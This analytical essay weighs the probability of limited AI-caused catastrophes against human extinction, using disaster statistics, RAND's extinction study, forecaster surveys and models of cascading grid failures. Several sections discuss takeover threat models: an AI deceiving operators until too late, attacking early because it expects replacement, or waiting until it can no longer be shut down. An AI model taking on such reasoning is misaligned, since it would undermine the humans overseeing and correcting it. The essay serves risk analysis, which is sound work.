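Steinhardt's *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* measures disasters by the share of humanity they killed. Since 1500, 11 wars, famines and epidemics have each killed at least 1% of the people then alive in less than ten years, so disasters of this size have occurred at a rate of about 2% a year. Their sizes roughly fit a power law with a = 1, which implies a rate of 0.2% a year for disasters that kill at least 10% of humanity, or about a 5% chance in 25 years. The 0.2% rate is equivalent to about one event since 1500, so it is based on very little data. Steinhardt also warns that earlier records are incomplete and that the decades since about 1960 have been unusually calm.

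The table applies each exponent to a curve that starts at 50 deaths and stops at 8 billion.

| Exponent a | Source of the exponent | Fall in probability from 50 deaths to 8 billion | Extinction's share of expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Illustration | 12,600-fold | 50% |
| 0.67 | Wars, Cirillo and Taleb | About 300,000-fold | 33% |
| 1 | Disasters that killed at least 1% of humanity, Steinhardt | 160-million-fold | 5% |
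| 1.4 | Terrorist attacks, Clauset and Woodard | About 300-billion-fold | 0.015% |

The last column shows why rare events can still matter most. When a = 0.5, events ten times deadlier are only about three times rarer, so each tenfold step up in size contributes about three times as many expected deaths as the one below it. Extinction then accounts for half of all expected deaths, although only one event in 12,600 causes it. When a = 1, every tenfold step contributes equally, and when a is above 1, smaller events contribute the most. A government could therefore accept that limited catastrophes are far more probable and still reasonably spend most of its effort on preventing extinction.

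These figures depend on the assumption that the curve continues unchanged to 8 billion deaths, and there are good reasons to doubt it. No war in Cirillo and Taleb's data killed more than 19% of humanity. The three curves for terrorism agree to within about a factor of three for an attack the size of September 11, but they would differ much more at a billion deaths, where there is no data to choose between them.

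Extending Steinhardt's line to extinction gives an implausibly high rate of about 0.02% a year, or one extinction every 5,000 years. Our species has existed for roughly 300,000 years, so we would have expected to die out about 60 times. Our survival is weaker evidence against that rate than it looks, because nobody would be here to do this calculation if humanity had died out. Catastrophes also spread less easily in the past. Cirillo and Taleb point out that a war in ancient Italy could not affect anyone in Australia, while a regional war today could draw in the whole world. Still, the most likely explanation is that the probability drops faster than the power law as the death toll approaches the entire population.

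The historical evidence that limited disasters greatly outnumber extinctions is strong for wars, epidemics and terrorist attacks. It is most relevant to the engineered epidemic and military escalation scenarios, where AI would add to dangers that already have a long record. It is much less informative about infrastructure errors, and it provides no information about an AI that deliberately tries to kill everyone.

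### What extinction requires

Extinction may be less probable than a limited catastrophe because the last survivors are the hardest to kill. RAND's 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examined whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. The team then tried to disprove this by examining nuclear war, engineered germs and deliberate heating of the climate.

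The team judged nuclear war the weakest of the three extinction threats. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, they thought some people would probably survive the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter. A germ that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. A combination of germs might come close to killing everyone it reached, but to cause extinction, the AI would also have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves.

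RAND did find one extinction threat. Someone who secretly made enough of certain very powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole Earth too hot to live on. RAND added that it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in this, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

In all three scenarios, an AI would need to have the goal of causing extinction, control key physical systems, persuade or deceive people until it was too late, and keep running after the people who maintained it had died. Any survivors would also have to be unable to support themselves or have children, as *Extinction of the human species* notes. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add that each step needs its own evidence, so evidence that AI could start a disaster does not establish that recovery would fail.

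A limited catastrophe can happen without most of the conditions that extinction requires. Criminals can cause a blackout without wanting anyone dead, and an epidemic can kill millions without reaching every island. An attempt at extinction that failed partway could also end as a limited catastrophe, which adds to the probability of limited catastrophes.

How much the extra conditions reduce the probability of extinction depends on whether they are independent. If each of RAND's four conditions has a 10% chance and all are independent, the chance of all four is one in 10,000. But a single development could produce several at once. An AI far better than people at planning and engineering might be able to deceive its operators, take over factories and build robots to maintain itself. If one breakthrough with a 10% chance produced all four conditions, their combined chance would be 10%, a thousand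 times higher. Of the four, the goal of causing extinction seems the least likely to follow automatically from greater ability, though some researchers argue that an AI could kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing something else.

The campaign group Existential Risk Observatory makes a different objection in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), arguing that RAND examined the wrong first step because conquerors rarely kill everyone they want to rule. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the Dutch population of 9 million, and the Netherlands surrendered. The share would still be tiny if it included deaths from the rest of the five-day invasion. An AI that had taken control by forcing a similar surrender could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed.

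This is a good reply to the claim that scattered populations protect humanity, because people living under an AI's control would have little opportunity to hide. It gives weaker support for a high probability of extinction, because the AI would first have to win control of the world and then want everyone dead. RAND also couldn't rule out extinction through pathogens, and it acknowledged that a capable attacker might combine several methods. Its work suggests that extinction would be difficult to cause, but doesn't estimate the probability.

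### What AI can already do

A limited catastrophe may also be more probable because it doesn't require better AI. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an assessment by experts from many countries, said that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). AI would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down. The break-ins during tests by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 weaken the point about access, because the models reached the working systems of real companies.

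By contrast, most of the reference scenarios need nothing on the list. Trading programs can sell at the same moment without planning anything, and a control system can put the wrong dose of chemicals in the water without hiding it. The South Korean breaches show that a criminal with today's tools can already carry out some of the steps in a serious cyberattack.

The evidence is weaker for the deadliest scenarios. The laboratory trial with novices suggests that an AI-assisted epidemic may require better models than those of mid-2025, or more skilled people. AI's part in the Minab school strike remains disputed. Present systems can clearly do harm, but the claim that they can do it on the scale of the larger reference scenarios is an inference from smaller incidents.

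This argument is also mainly about timing. Suppose that limited AI catastrophes have a 1% chance each year, and that no AI could cause extinction for another ten years. Over those ten years, the chance of at least one limited catastrophe would be about 10%, while the chance of extinction by AI would be zero. But if the AI that arrived afterwards had a 20% chance of killing everyone, extinction could become the more probable outcome over a longer period. Present capabilities therefore give a good reason to expect a limited catastrophe first, but a much weaker reason to expect that extinction will remain less probable through the rest of the century.

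### Would a superintelligent AI stop halfway?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that an AI able to defeat humanity would not begin with a clumsy partial attack, because people could then shut it down. They also deny that harm rises in proportion to ability. They argue that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence (the ability to far outperform people at nearly every kind of mental work) would not destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to becoming hominids did not travel a tenth of the distance to the moon.

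If they are right, AI would do comparatively little damage while people could still stop it, and then it would kill everyone. A smooth curve fitted to the sizes of past disasters would badly underestimate the chance of extinction, because the mid-sized disasters that normally lead up to it would be missing. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

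In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin puts 29% on extinction or a tiny, powerless remnant of humanity being kept alive, 8% on superintelligence killing between 1% and 99% of people, and 63% on it killing fewer than 1%. Levin gives the middle outcome a low probability partly because people would probably fight back rather than die passively as an AI-run industry expanded around them.

However, 1% of humanity is more than 80 million people. That exceeds Cirillo and Taleb's estimate of 73 million deaths in the Second World War, the deadliest event in their data. Levin's "fewer than 1%" therefore includes almost every disaster that this subject covers, from 50 deaths to tens of millions. Outcomes can cluster at the extremes as a share of humanity and still include many catastrophes that kill thousands or millions. The clustering argument is a serious objection to the prediction that AI will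 kill a billion people without causing extinction, but a much weaker one to the prediction that AI will contribute to a blackout, a crash or an epidemic.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a less capable AI could cause a limited disaster. One of their examples is a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon that devastates the population. None of the six reference scenarios requires an AI whose goal is to kill everyone. Most begin with criminals, officers, lenders or engineers, whose aims and resources are limited.

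Even a hostile AI might cause only a limited catastrophe. It could misjudge its strength, or attack too early because it expected its developer to replace it with a newer model. Several AI systems with different goals might also interfere with one another. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that an AI weak enough to make such mistakes is probably too weak to do enormous damage. That may be true of the first attempts, but it becomes less plausible as companies and armed forces give imperfect systems more control over important equipment.

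Other researchers accept that an AI might take over but doubt that it would kill everyone. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that a takeover would kill a large fraction of people, but that literal extinction seems unlikely. A common reason for this view is that a superintelligence could keep people alive with a very small share of its resources, so even slight concern for them might be enough. But if the survivors could never regain control, the takeover would still be an existential catastrophe. In that case, the argument is a reason to lower the probability of extinction, but not to raise the probability of a catastrophe from which humanity can recover.

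Much of the disagreement is about a few probabilities. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a hostile superintelligence will appear by a certain date, and a 50% chance that it would then kill everyone. Those figures make extinction 15% likely. Limited catastrophes are more probable only if the total chance of having one without extinction is above 15%. The 30% estimate depends heavily on how fast AI improves and how well developers can control it, and the death tolls of past wars and epidemics are almost no help in predicting either.

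### What old rates can say about a new danger

A short calculation shows why the historical curve can't settle the matter. Let q be the share of future disasters in which a new kind of AI kills everyone. The formula then becomes:

P(X ≥ x) = (1 − q)(x/m)^(−a) + q

With a = 1 and m = 50 deaths, the old part of the curve gives extinction a chance of one in 160 million per event. If q is only one in a thousand, the chance is about 160,000 times higher. Disasters from before such an AI existed would look the same whether q was zero, one in a thousand or one in two, so fitting the curve to them more closely would not help estimate q.

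Even without a new mechanism, the record is too short to exclude small risks. If each of Cirillo and Taleb's 565 conflicts had carried a 0.5% chance of extinction, humanity would still have had about a 6% chance of surviving them all. A published *Discussion* of Clauset and Woodard's paper (2014) warned more broadly about predicting rare events from history alone. In their *Rejoinder*, Clauset and Woodard (2014) answered that the sizes of terrorist attacks are remarkably regular worldwide, which suggests that analysts can estimate the chance of large attacks from much smaller ones. That is a reasonable answer for terrorism if the causes stay broadly the same, but a hostile superintelligence would be a different cause.

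History can still help identify which new technologies deserve concern. Steinhardt notes that none of the many technologies people have invented has killed 1% of humanity within a decade, which is a reason to start with a low estimate for any new one. But the worst past disasters came largely from things that copy themselves, such as germs, and from coordinated groups, such as armies. AI systems can copy themselves and may learn to coordinate in very large numbers. Counting past disasters gives a 5% chance that one will kill at least a tenth of humanity in the next 25 years, and Steinhardt adds 10 percentage points for AI as a personal judgement based on these similarities.

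Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* compares AI with several reference classes, or groups of past cases, to get a starting estimate of the chance that superhuman AI causes extinction by 2070. The table gives the averages over 50 years for four of these classes, weighted by how relevant Freitas-Groff thought each case was.

| Reference class | Average estimate of extinction | Range |
|---|---|---|
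| Arrival of a much more capable species | 6.7% | 0–67% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% | 0.6–6.3% |
| Harm from AI systems so far | 0.07% | 0–0.1% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and biological attacks | 0.005% | 0–0.06% |

The averages differ by a factor of more than a thousand, and even the average in a single row depends on debatable choices about which species to count. About half of all species of very large animals died out after humans spread around the world. If humans are the only comparable newcomers, the starting estimate is 50%. If all eight species of great ape count as intelligent newcomers, and the other seven caused no extinctions, the average falls to about 6%. Counting all 450 or so primate species lowers it to 0.1%.

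The estimate from earlier inventions uses a standard formula for an event that has never happened. It starts by treating extinction and survival as equally likely. After n threatening inventions without an extinction, the chance that the next one causes extinction is 1/(2n + 2), so ten such inventions give one in 22, or 4.5%. Freitas-Groff thinks this method probably overestimates the chance, because it leaves out everything else known about human survival.

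Deadly AI incidents are the reference class closest to the subject, but also one of the least useful. AI systems had killed people in at most a few dozen incidents, and more reasonably fewer than ten, so Freitas-Groff is very sceptical of any curve fitted to them. For biological attacks, a power law gives each terrorist attack about a one in 89,000 chance of killing 8 billion people. Like the other calculations, this one is weak because it extends a curve far beyond any attack that has happened.

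Freitas-Groff's estimates of the probability of extinction by 2070 range from one in 10,000 to one in six, with averages between 0.03% and 4% depending on the method. The estimated share of humanity's present resources that AI would control is much higher, at 5% to 60%. On these figures, people are much more likely to lose a large share of their power to AI than to die out.

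## What probabilities do forecasters give?

Researchers can't determine from past disasters how dangerous a new kind of AI would be, so they also ask people for their judgement. The broadest recent set of answers comes from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's survey panel. LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, was about major risks.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Most of the superforecasters in the survey earned that title by ranking in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament on world events run by an American intelligence research agency.

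### A major harm event by 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that an AI-driven event would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Murphy and colleagues found that the public expects slower AI progress than experts do on most measures, which may explain the public's lower figure.

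The institute also asked when the event would happen if it did. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031 and a 50% chance that it would happen by 2035. Multiplying these figures by the experts' 62% gives a rough overall chance of 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. The same calculation for superforecasters gives about 18% and 35%.

These products are only approximate, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of an event by 2050 at 62%, 90% and 30%, and the chance that it happens by 2031, if it happens by 2050, at 10%, 25% and 80%. The medians are 62% and 25%, and their product is about 16%. But multiplying each forecaster's own two numbers gives 6%, 22.5% and 24% for 2031, so the true median is 22.5%. If their conditional chances were 60%, 10% and 25% instead, the two medians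 would stay the same, but the true median for 2031 would be 9%.

A constant risk of 4% a year from the middle of 2026 would give about a 32% chance by the end of 2035 and 63% by the end of 2050, almost exactly what the experts' rough answers imply. The typical forecast therefore doesn't include a sharp rise in danger, even though AI is improving quickly. Forecasters may expect safeguards to improve at a similar pace, or they may not have checked whether their answers fit together. AI executives are far more worried about the near future and expect a major disaster within 12 months, according to an insider in Tech Times UK's *AI Companies Reportedly Expect a Major Disaster Within 12 Months* (2026).

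Forecasters most often chose errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks, as the cause of the event. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon. Of the six reference scenarios, infrastructure error and cyberattack therefore look the most likely to cross a low threshold. The order doesn't show which cause would do the most harm. An engineered epidemic would count as deliberate weaponisation, near the bottom of the list, yet it could kill far more people than any transport accident. The military category also includes a single badly aimed strike, even if it doesn't start or enlarge a war.

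### A global catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

The survey also covered a much larger event, an AI-related global catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Experts gave separate forecasts for slow AI progress, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and for rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the experts' forecasts with no scenario specified and the median forecasts of four leading AI models.

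| Chance of an AI-related global catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no scenario specified | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models, no scenario specified | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The experts' figure for 2030 is about 12 times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, and for the later dates it is five times as high. Optimists and pessimists agreed that this was mainly because fast progress leaves governments and the public less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever grow so large, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AI progress, since a world with rapid AI progress might also differ in other ways, such as more intense rivalry between states.

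Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was about 30%.

These figures support the claim that limited catastrophes are more likely than extinction. Experts gave a 62% chance of a major harm event by 2050 and a 2% chance of an AI-related global catastrophe. Even if every global catastrophe ended in extinction, the chance of a smaller event would be about 60%, or 30 times the chance of extinction.

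But the experts also think that very large disasters are far more common, relative to small ones, among AI disasters than among wars. A 62% chance by 2050 is equivalent to about 4% a year, and a 2% chance to about 0.08% a year, so by the median forecasts the global catastrophe is about 50 times rarer than the harm event. The catastrophe's threshold, a tenth of humanity, is 16 million times the harm event's threshold of 50 people. If AI disasters varied in size as wars do, with an exponent of 0.67, the larger event would be about 67,000 times rarer. The experts may believe that advanced AI could cause an enormous catastrophe by a route that past disasters didn't follow, or people may find it hard to give a probability as small as one in 100,000.

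The AI models gave higher figures than the experts for every date. For 2050, they ranged from 1.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. AI models have become good at ordinary forecasting. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by an average of only 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance. However, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) points out that researchers don't yet know how far this success extends to less conventional questions, such as forecasts that depend on another event happening first. Questions about unprecedented catastrophes are at least as unconventional, so the models' figures are best treated as a few more opinions.

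### Cybercrime, democracy and government restrictions

The rest of the survey is less directly about catastrophes but is relevant to two of the reference scenarios. The FBI received reports of nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, more than double the $10.3 billion reported in 2022. The median expert expected reported losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Experts gave a one-in-four chance that losses would be at least $93 billion if progress is rapid.

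Even $93 billion would fall short of the survey's $100 billion threshold, and it would be the total from many separate crimes. Many respondents expected most of the increase to come from deception, such as faked videos and personalised messages. The forecasts are therefore good evidence that experts expect AI to make fraud worse, but weak evidence about an attack that shuts down a country's banks or power stations.

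The institute measured democracy with the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which classes two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. When given no scenario, the median expert expected about two in 2040. In a scenario with rapid AI progress, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight countries would become authoritarian by 2040, and a 5% chance that at least three would. The eight are the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada.

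Forecasters who gave higher figures argued that AI strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression. A shift to authoritarian rule would be a serious loss of freedom for hundreds of millions of people, but it would not always match the seizure-of-power scenario, because a government can also become authoritarian lawfully, through elections and new laws. The forecasts don't show whether people could later reverse the shift.

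Experts and superforecasters also gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, just after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models.

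### The 2022 tournament

An earlier study, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, asked similar questions before ChatGPT became popular. From June to October 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts, explained them and tried to persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert forecast was a 20% chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction by then. The superforecasters' medians were 9% and 1%.

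Subtracting the chance of extinction from the chance of catastrophe gives the rough chance of a catastrophe with survivors, which is 14% for experts and 8% for superforecasters. The experts' figure is less than twice the superforecasters', whereas their chance of extinction was six times as high. Both groups thought a catastrophe was more likely to leave survivors than to cause extinction, by a little over two to one among experts and eight to one among superforecasters.

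The LEAP experts of 2026 were less worried than the experts in the 2022 tournament, although AI had improved a great deal since then. With no scenario specified, they gave a 10% chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100, which is half the figure from the tournament's experts and close to that from its superforecasters. This is probably because the two studies recruited different people. The tournament looked for specialists in existential risk, while LEAP looked for people whom policymakers might consult about AI. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of its superforecasters, and many effective altruists worry about human extinction. Half of the tournament's experts also dropped out, compared with 19% of its superforecasters, so the experts who finished may have been unusually interested in extreme risks.

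Few people changed their minds during the tournament, even though the institute paid them for being persuasive. The institute tried again in 2023 with a smaller project, published in 2024. It brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks of reading, discussion and video calls. They forecast the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause human extinction or a collapse so severe that humanity would not recover for at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% over the project, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, leaving the first more than 160 times the second.

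Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. They did not expect to resolve it soon. One of the best short-term tests they found was whether evaluators would discover before 2030 that AI systems could operate and protect themselves without human help, but the institute estimated that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap. The deeper disagreement was about how to reason. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that humans drove many less intelligent species to extinction when they arrived.

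When the institute asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or very low wellbeing, the groups nearly agreed, with the sceptics giving 30% and the concerned group 40%. Part of this agreement comes from the much longer period, because people who disagree about when AI will become very powerful may still agree that it eventually will. Even so, people with very different views about extinction can agree that AI will probably do serious damage. This fits the results of the tournament and LEAP, where superforecasters thought a major harm event slightly more likely than experts did.

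### How accurate were they?

By September 2025, the institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and it assessed the forecasts in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
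| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters' estimates of catastrophe may also have been too low, but this evidence doesn't establish that. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as energy and nuclear weapons. Both groups were too optimistic about clean technology. For example, superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. People who had made more accurate short-term forecasts were no more or less worried about long-term risks.

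The check also gives little reason to trust any single forecaster's number. Participants easily beat educated members of the public, but individually they did no better than the simple rules of assuming that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but a median can't correct a mistake that most of the group shares, such as expecting AI to improve more slowly than it does.

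### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025), the institute also surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top general forecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. If those yearly rates held for ten years, the chance over the decade would be 3% and 14% respectively.

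Most participants thought that AI would not reach this level until after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025. Taken literally, the study then implies an annual risk of 1.5%, five times what the experts had believed. But people who learn that AI has passed a test years early might also decide that the test was a poor measure of danger.

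Later evidence suggests that many did. After o3's result, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median probability they gave for an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage was again 0.3%. The comparison is loose because these were different people answering a slightly different question. Still, it suggests that forecasters may not change their estimates as their conditional forecasts imply when the condition is met.

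Parry and colleagues also asked the group to predict the results of the laboratory trial that gave novices access to AI. The median forecast was that 12% would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with both the internet and AI. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. After hearing the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the probability of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

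Forecasters underestimated AI's exam scores and overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. Superforecasters came closest on the laboratory trial, predicting a 16% success rate with AI, while the virologists predicted 40%. But superforecasters had been the least accurate on the exam scores. A general tendency to expect less from AI would explain both results. Forecasters expected a repeat of the trial in 2030 to show an 11% success rate with AI, and they may again be underestimating how quickly AI improves.

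The experts in the study also thought that precautions could make a large difference. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25%. That fell to 0.4% if AI companies also kept their models' inner workings private and made their safeguards harder to bypass, and if the law required firms that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. These forecasts are opinions, not measurements of the policies' effects, but they suggest that experts think governments and companies can largely control the danger.

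### Wording and incentives

How a question is asked can change the answer enormously. When the institute asked members of the public for the chance of extinction as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", rather than as a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. People who see a percentage may think first of numbers between 1 and 99, while odds may remind them of lotteries. An employee of the institute thought that experts and superforecasters would be less susceptible to this effect, but the tournament didn't test this. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, acknowledged that forecasts of such unlikely events are hard to elicit. This problem affects the 2% forecast for a global catastrophe much more than the 62% forecast for a harm event.

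The institute reported that experts answering an early LEAP question gave a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the institute had instead asked them what percentage of the panel would describe progress as rapid in 2030. Someone certain that progress would be moderate might still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, and would answer 20% rather than zero. The institute corrected its description and maintained that its main findings still held. This matters because the catastrophe forecasts for slow and rapid progress are most useful to someone who knows how likely each scenario is. The 23% also dates from 2025, so the panel might answer differently now.

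Surveys are hard to compare because they use different thresholds and definitions of AI. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* describes a Manifold question that has a threshold of $1 billion of direct damage, counts each death as $10 million and requires the AI to be "sufficiently advanced". An error in a simple control program that killed 60 people could therefore satisfy the LEAP question but not Manifold's, because the deaths would count as only $600 million and the program would not be advanced enough. The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues used another threshold, and its experts gave each of 24 AI risks more than a 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome.

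Forecasters have the weakest incentives to be accurate on the most serious questions. Someone who makes a bad forecast about next year's election will soon find out, but nobody could reward a correct forecast of human extinction. The tournament tried to address this by paying people for persuasive explanations and for predicting other participants' answers. Those who were best at predicting others' views also gave lower estimates of every risk. Their skill shows that they understood the group's opinion, but that opinion could be wrong.

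Forecasts deserve some trust on questions whose answers become known. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts, in which events generally happened about as often as the collective forecasts implied. The analysis also found systematic bias in some of the areas with the most serious consequences, and its forecasts looked hours to years ahead, not decades. Forecasting a major harm event by 2031 is much more like these forecasts than forecasting a global catastrophe by 2100 is, and forecasters will learn within a few years whether their 16% estimate for 2031 was reasonable.

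## How have past failures spread through power grids, software and markets?

Forecasters in the LEAP survey most often expected a major harm event to come from an AI error in critical infrastructure or a cyberattack. The size of such an event would depend on how failures spread, and older blackouts, computer attacks and market crashes provide much better evidence about that than the AI incidents so far.

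Cascades and common-mode failures need different defences. Engineers can stop a cascade by cutting the links between systems, so that one failure no longer causes the next. Cutting links doesn't help against a common-mode failure, because every system already contains the same fault. Engineers must instead build the systems from different components, or find the fault before it causes failures.

### How coupled networks collapse

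Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. If a power station fails, the computers it supplies shut down. Other stations then lose their control signals and stop, which cuts the power to more computers. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) gives an example in which the failure of one station blacks out more than half of the system.

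Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. It has two networks of equal size. Each power station depends on one computer, and that computer depends on the same station. Random links also join stations to other stations, and computers to other computers. A station or computer works only if its partner works and its own network still connects it to the largest surviving group. A cascade then goes as follows:

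1. Some power stations fail, and their partner computers fail with them.
2. The power network breaks into pieces. Stations outside the largest piece stop, and so do their computers.
3. The computer network has different links, so it breaks in different places. Computers outside its largest piece stop, and so do their stations.
4. The power network breaks up further, and the process repeats until the damage stops spreading or nothing works.

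The table solves the model's equations for networks in which each station or computer has an average of four links.

| Stations that fail at the start | Still working if the power network stands alone | Still working if the two networks are coupled |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |

The coupled system collapses abruptly and completely once the initial loss passes about 38.6%. A power network on its own would shrink gradually and fall apart only after losing 75% of its stations. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks (2020)*, a review of later research, describes the same contrast between coupled and isolated networks.

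The equations show why the collapse is abrupt. Let p be the share of stations that survive the initial failure, k the average number of links, and s the chance that a surviving station's own network still connects it to the working group. For a single network:

s = 1 − exp(−kps)

For two coupled networks of the same kind:

s = 1 − exp(−kps²)

The square appears because a neighbour is useful only if it has a working connection in both networks. When s is 0.1, s² is 0.01, so a small working group in a coupled system has too few useful neighbours to sustain itself. The system can keep either a large working group or none.

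An operator watching halfway through the collapse might also reasonably conclude that the worst was over. If 40% of stations fail at the start, the share still working drops from 60% to 53% and then 43%. The losses then shrink to about 1.5 percentage points a step before growing again, and nothing works after about 15 steps.

Buldyrev and colleagues also found that a few highly connected hubs help a single network survive random failures but make coupled networks more fragile. A hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other, and the hub fails when that node does.

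The model explains how a collapse can be sudden, but its 38.6% threshold doesn't apply to any real country. It has no batteries, repair crews or operators, and it assumes that every station stops as soon as its computer does. It also leaves out overloads and abnormal voltages, which cause failures in real grids. A backup generator or a crew that can run a station by hand would break some of the links the cascade depends on.

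### The blackouts of 2003 and 2025

On August 14, 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working shortly after 2 p.m., and the control room staff didn't notice. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes how three high-voltage lines then sagged into trees and shut off. Their electricity moved to other lines, which became overloaded. Just after 4 p.m. another major line shut off, and the failures spread across much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario within minutes.

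The blackout affected about 50 million people, according to the inquiry's *Interim Report* (2003). Some parts of the United States had no power for two days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The Task Force put the cost in the United States at $4 billion to $10 billion. The cascade stopped because the disturbance weakened with distance and because some areas split off with enough generation to supply themselves.

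The inquiry concluded that the utility could have averted the blackout by cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the last major line failed. The blackout eventually cut off 61,800 megawatts, about 40 times as much. But the operators had no working alarms, so they didn't know they needed to act. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the industry body responsible for grid reliability, says that "blaming a tree for contacting a line serves no useful purpose". It instead holds accountable the organisations whose job was to keep trees away from the lines.

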